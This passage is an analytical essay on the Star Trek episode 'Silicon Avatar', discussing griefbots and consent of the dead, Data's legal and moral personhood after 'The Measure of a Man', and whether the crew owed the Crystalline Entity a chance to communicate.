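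They do discuss a real case that resembles the episode's ending. In 2025 an Arizona court sentenced the man who had shot Chris Pelkey in a road-rage incident. At the hearing, an AI-generated video showed Pelkey speaking words of forgiveness, and the judge said he loved it. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. She told Scientific American that she wrote what she knew her brother, who was more forgiving than she was, would have said. Like Data, she drew a conclusion about the dead from what she knew of them, but she then presented it in the dead man's own voice, which Data refused to do.

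Spitale and Germani think courts shouldn't allow this. The experience of dying might have changed Pelkey's outlook, and no record of his life could include it. The same gap weakens Data's guess about Renny, but he offers it as his own opinion. Pelkey's sister may well have been right about her brother, but the video made her testimony look like his.

They propose that a griefbot be "archivistic rather than generative", preserving what the dead person left without adding to it, and that it always make plain that it is artificial. Data meets the first requirement when he reads the journal, and both when he refuses at the end. A bot that followed the rule strictly would have told Marr that there was no such file and stopped there, which might have been kinder.

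### What the colonists agreed to

Spitale and Germani also think a good griefbot needs the consent of the person it imitates, given while that person is alive. Nobody in "Silicon Avatar" asks whether the colonists consented, and Data doesn't hesitate over it. They may have been glad to have their logs preserved, but that wouldn't mean Renny had agreed to let an android tell his mother about his girlfriend.

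The paper gives an example close to Renny's case, in which someone might not mind their family reading their diary after they die, but object to an AI using it to make up new statements in their name. By that standard, reading Marr the entry addressed to her is the easiest to defend. Telling her about the girlfriend is harder to defend, and speaking as Renny to approve of the killing would have been worst, because he could neither agree to it nor correct it.

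The law currently does little to protect the dead. The European Union's data-protection rules, for instance, don't cover them. Spitale and Germani would give control of a griefbot to the dead person's heirs or estate, mainly to keep it away from companies. In Renny's case, control would presumably go to Marr, who is also the person most eager to have him say something he never wrote. Her control would therefore need limits, such as Spitale and Germani's rule against inventing new material.

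Data also has the journals of the other 410 colonists. Marr is an expert on the attack that killed them, yet she learns only by accident that Data has her son's journals, so other relatives probably don't know about the journals of their own family members. Data could offer them what he offered her, though this would intrude somewhat on the privacy of people who can no longer object. Viewers never learn whether he has tried.

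## Is Data a person, and is the Entity owed anything?

When Marr asks whether "your android" was on Melona IV, Riker answers, "Lieutenant Commander Data was there, yes." She talks about Data as ship's equipment, and Riker corrects her by using his rank. Memory Alpha, which quotes the exchange, calls it the first sign of her hostility. Marr and Riker disagree about Data's personhood, meaning whether he has rights and can be wronged in a way that property can't.

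Riker knows the case against Data better than anyone else aboard, because he once had to argue it at a hearing.

### The ruling in "The Measure of a Man"

In this episode from February 1989, Commander Bruce Maddox, a cyberneticist, wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids like him. Data resigns from Starfleet to avoid the procedure. Maddox says Data can't resign because he is Starfleet's property. Phillipa Louvois, the Starfleet lawyer who has to decide, at first agrees with Maddox. Picard challenges her ruling, and since she has no staff, she makes him argue for Data and Riker argue against.

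Riker thinks the case is wrong but argues it well. Reactor recounts that he has Data bend steel with his bare hands, removes Data's forearm and finally switches him off. Maddox calls Data "it" for almost the whole episode. La Polla's *Data and Baudrillard* quotes a version of Riker's speech in which Riker does the same, but TrekCore's *Episode Quotes* has "his" instead.

Maddox defines sentience as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard shows that Data has the first two, but he can't prove that Data is conscious. He asks the court what it will have done if Data turns out to be conscious in even the smallest degree. Maddox plans to build hundreds of androids, and Guinan, the ship's bartender, has helped Picard see that a race of "disposable creatures" would be a race of slaves. This argument should move even someone who thinks Data probably isn't conscious, since enslaving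 a race by mistake would be far worse than letting one machine refuse an experiment.

Louvois rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property, and that he is free to choose. She doesn't know whether he or she has a soul. Calling him a machine does little to settle whether he is a person. Picard had told his officers in "Datalore" that humans are "merely a different variety of machine", according to Memory Alpha.

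Some scholars take the ruling to extend personhood to artificial beings. Norgard (2024), in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*, correctly objects that Louvois never says so. But property can't refuse anything, so Louvois has given Data at least one of a person's rights without deciding whether he is a person.

Later episodes show how much she left open. In "The Offspring", an admiral wants to take Data's daughter, Lal, away from him, and Picard complains that Starfleet admits the androids' sentience but ignores their liberties, as Reactor describes. In the *Voyager* episode "Author, Author" (2001), an arbiter gives the holographic doctor control over a novel he has written but isn't prepared to rule that the doctor is a person.

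Marr's threat to have Data taken apart piece by piece therefore partly conflicts with Louvois's ruling. Like Maddox, she would need Data's consent for research. But Louvois was protecting an officer whom nobody had accused of anything, and she didn't say what Starfleet might do to a guilty android. A human officer suspected of helping to kill colonists would get a court martial, but Marr proposes to treat Data as a faulty machine, even though she accuses him of a crime that only a person could commit.

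Rebecca Rosen finds that in *Star Trek: Picard*, both high-minded researchers and black-market dealers treat synthetic beings as collections of parts. One research institute keeps B-4, the android into which Data copied his memories, in pieces in a drawer.

The philosopher Anand Vaidya disagrees with Maddox's plan. In an essay discussed in Mind Matters' *Is It Ethical To Scrap Star Trek’s Commander Data for Research?*, he reasons that if AIs have moral standing, they may have a right to life, and then nobody can simply dismantle them. Marr's remarks in the cave suggest a reason to deny that Data has any moral standing.

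### Can anyone wrong a being without feelings?

"You can't feel anything, can you?" Marr says, when her accusations have no effect. She never spells out what she thinks follows, but an argument that would excuse her goes like this:

1. Nothing anyone says hurts Data.
2. So Data can't feel anything.
3. A being that can't feel anything has no interests, because nothing is good or bad for it.
4. Nobody can wrong a being that has no interests.

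Data himself confirms the first step, but Lynch had doubts about it. In his review *Silicon Avatar*, he wrote that Data's "professed complete lack of emotions" didn't fit his behaviour in earlier episodes, citing "The Measure of a Man", in which Data packs a hologram of Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate, and tells the court that she was special to him. In "Data's Day", he records a day in his life for Maddox, with particular emphasis on friendship. Memory Alpha's page on that episode describes his attitude to a coming wedding as "not-quite-emotional anticipation". Even so, Lynch admired the cave scene and the ending of "Silicon Avatar", which depend on Data having no feelings.

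Even if Data is right about himself, the second step doesn't follow from the first. Some people don't mind insults but still dislike being cold. But "Silicon Avatar" plainly presents Data as having no feelings of any kind, so the third step matters more.

Data behaves as though some things are bad for him. He refuses Maddox's procedure partly because he thinks something in his memories wouldn't survive it. He also asks Picard why Starfleet doesn't make every officer replace their eyes with a visor like La Forge's, since it detects more than human eyes do. He means that nobody has to give up parts of their body to be more useful to Starfleet, and he expects the same rule to cover him.

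In "The Most Toys" (1990), a collector named Kivas Fajo kidnaps Data and wants him to sit in a display chair, but Data refuses. When Fajo brings a rival to admire him, Data stands so still that the rival sees only a dull mannequin. Fajo knocks him over with a force field, and the rival remarks, "He falls well." Reactor's account of the scene shows Data pursuing an aim of his own against the wishes of the man who claims to own him.

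Data's music is weaker evidence. When Marr visits his quarters, he is alone, playing a prelude by Francisco Tárrega on the guitar. He already plays the violin and the oboe, and apparently nobody has asked him to learn a third instrument. Norgard points out that people around Data tend to say his art lacks a spark of personality, and that the series never settles whether artificial beings create or only imitate. But that is a doubt about how good his playing is, and even a student who copies every phrase from a recording has an interest in being left to practise.

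A sceptic can reply that a chess program also "avoids" losing its queen, and nobody wrongs it by taking the queen. So purposeful behaviour doesn't prove that Data has interests. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), gives an example which suggests that the missing element is consciousness. He imagines beings he calls Vulcans, after *Star Trek*'s unemotional species, who are conscious and have plans but never feel pleasure or pain. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save time on the way to work. If he is right, the third step is false, because the Vulcan has a great deal to lose.

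But Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious, and he doubts that a being without consciousness could matter morally in its own right. Consciousness is the one item on Maddox's list that Picard couldn't prove. Marr's test in the cave doesn't help, because neither a conscious being without emotions nor an unconscious machine would flinch. She can conclude only that she doesn't know whether she can wrong Data, so Picard's argument about the consequences of a mistake applies to her as well.

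### Machine, then son

By the time Marr visits Data's quarters, she no longer acts as if the argument were sound. She apologises to him, which would make little sense if he couldn't be wronged. This is the closest she comes to recognising Data himself. She has also told him that she finds him comfortable to talk to, as one would tell a colleague.

It doesn't last, because she soon wants Renny more than Data's company. The Doux Reviews reviewer saw something like abuse in how she keeps pressing Data until he takes the role of her child. The reviewer thought she revealed so much of herself only because Data seemed safe, since she thought he had no feelings and she could use him. On that reading, the same belief explains both her cruelty to him in the cave and her later intimacy with him.

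Data doesn't object to reading the journal and may not mind, but people can be wronged without minding. If a man's colleagues secretly use his research to build a weapon, they have wronged him even if he never finds out. Marr does something similar when she turns the signal she and Data developed for talking to the Entity into a way of killing it.

Norgard draws on the philosopher Rebecca Raphael, who argues that science fiction treats artificial beings as "disqualified" humans, and that Data's lack of emotion works as a disqualifying disability. Norgard adds that people rarely judge such beings on their own terms. Marr never considers Data as an android who plays the guitar, keeps his promises and would rather not be taken apart. At first she finds him too unlike a human to deserve courtesy, and at the end he matters to her because she takes him for a particular human.

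### Data as a judge of Marr

Data's last speech does not prove that he has a moral sense, because most of it is a prediction about Renny. Data never says that killing the Entity was wrong. The plainest judgement he makes himself is that Marr has destroyed her career.

The Jerz's Literacy Weblog post *Silicon Avatar* contrasts Picard's evident disgust with Data's offer to stay with Marr. Data owes her nothing after the way she has treated him, and he has no feelings that would draw him to her, yet he seems to have decided that someone ought to stay with her.

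In a harder example, from "The Most Toys," Fajo murders his assistant and threatens to kill others unless Data obeys. Data aims a weapon at him, and Fajo taunts him, saying an android can't feel the rage needed to fire. Data says he can't permit this to continue, and he has apparently pulled the trigger when the Enterprise beams him away. He could fire without rage because he believed more people would die otherwise.

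Data is a moral agent, someone who can do right or wrong, because he can judge and act on moral reasons. It doesn't strictly follow that others can wrong him. Companies can break the law and be punished for it, but people don't think companies suffer. However, a company acts through people who have rights of their own, while Data makes his own decisions and answers for them himself. It would be unfair for Starfleet to hold him to an officer's duties and then let a visiting scientist take him apart.

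### The case for talking to the Entity

Picard offers the Entity more than Louvois was prepared to offer Data, saying that it "has as much right to be here as we do." Norgard finds it telling that Starfleet treats space jellyfish and a disembodied consciousness in a nebula with respect while hesitating over its own androids. The idea of rights also appears in the title of a piece of music for the episode in Jay Chattaway's papers, listed as *Score -- Cue M32 -- Rights Of An Entity* (West Virginia and Regional History Center, 1991).

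Picard also proposes finding out what the Entity needs and supplying it from somewhere else. When he compares the Entity to a whale eating cuttlefish, Marr replies, "We're not talking about cuttlefish, we're talking about people."

She is right that the comparison settles very little. It shows that the Entity may not deserve blame, but people may still stop a blameless attacker. A bystander may use force against a sleepwalker who is about to shoot someone, for example. Picard accepts this, since he is willing to fire on the Entity if he has to. He and Marr disagree about whether to try talking first.

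Riker objects that trying to communicate with the Entity might lose them their only chance to stop it. It has killed thousands of people and has just emptied the Kallisko, and if it escapes while the crew are working on their greeting, they will be partly responsible for the next deaths. Picard answers by bringing up Carmen Davila, which questions Riker's motives but doesn't address his argument. DeCandido made a similar move in his Reactor rewatch. He called Marr's case "perfectly legitimate" but thought her breakdown undermined it, and that Riker's flirting with Davila undermined his. Perhaps it does as drama, but neither affects the danger to the two inhabited planets ahead.

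Cliff Bole, the director, defended Picard against the charge of wild optimism. He said talking to the Entity wasn't naive "if you can control the fact it won't happen again", and he thought the crew knew they could handle it if they were wrong. Bole's condition is the right one, but the crew had less reason for confidence than he suggests. Nobody had tested Marr's modified torpedo on the Entity, and Picard admits in his log that the meeting could be a catastrophe.

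A commenter at Doux Reviews observes that the Entity strips whole planets, so it must be driving millions of species to extinction, and that if it can reproduce there will be more like it. Sparing only the planets with people on them would still sacrifice life on other planets to keep one creature alive. Picard hopes to feed it some other way, but he doesn't yet know what the food would be, and any substitute would have to avoid this problem too.

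### What its reply changes

Lynch took the pattern in the Entity's answering signal as an almost certain sign of intelligence. A pattern alone doesn't make the Entity a person, and Data hasn't yet deciphered it. But the reply makes a peaceful solution much more likely, and killing in defence of others is justified only when nothing less will protect them. While the Entity is exchanging signals with the Enterprise, it isn't killing anyone. Riker, who had wanted it dead, is as outraged as Picard when Marr destroys it, and DeCandido credits him for that.

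Marr's beam also counts against her, though she may not have noticed. It proves that the ship could destroy the Entity at close range, as Bole's condition required. If she had told Picard about it, he could have kept talking with a working weapon in reserve.

Intelligence can also hurt the Entity's case. The Doux reviewer worried that a thinking Entity might be an intentional killer rather than a "space whale". The conflict with "Datalore" that Lynch complained about strengthens that worry, because Lore talked to the Entity in English while several of the crew watched. If the Entity can follow English, it is hard to believe it never noticed that the people it ate could talk.

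Another Doux commenter suggests an innocent explanation. Lore was a machine, so the Entity may not realise that organic life can think. That would be the reverse of Marr's mistake about Data, and the crew would have had every reason to tell the Entity that they can think. If it did know, Picard can no longer compare it to a whale, but he has an even better reason to believe he could bargain with it or threaten it.

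*Star Trek Visions of Law and Justice*, a 2003 collection edited by Robert Chaires and Bradley Chilton, applies the Federation's law to debates in modern American courts, according to Garcia's review. One question in the book is whether the Entity still has a right to life after killing so many. On the usual view of self-defence, past killings don't permanently cancel that right. An attacker loses its protection while stopping him requires killing him, and regains it when he surrenders. The Entity hadn't surrendered, and if it had broken off contact and headed for the inhabited planets, Riker's argument for killing it would have been very strong. Data, who was ready to shoot Fajo to prevent more deaths, might well have agreed with him. But once the Entity had answered the crew's signals, they owed it a chance to understand what they were asking it to stop.

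Riker gets another chance to communicate, this time with other crystalline entities, in Christopher L. Bennett's *Star Trek* novel *Orion's Hounds*. He now commands his own ship and, as DeCandido notes, he succeeds.
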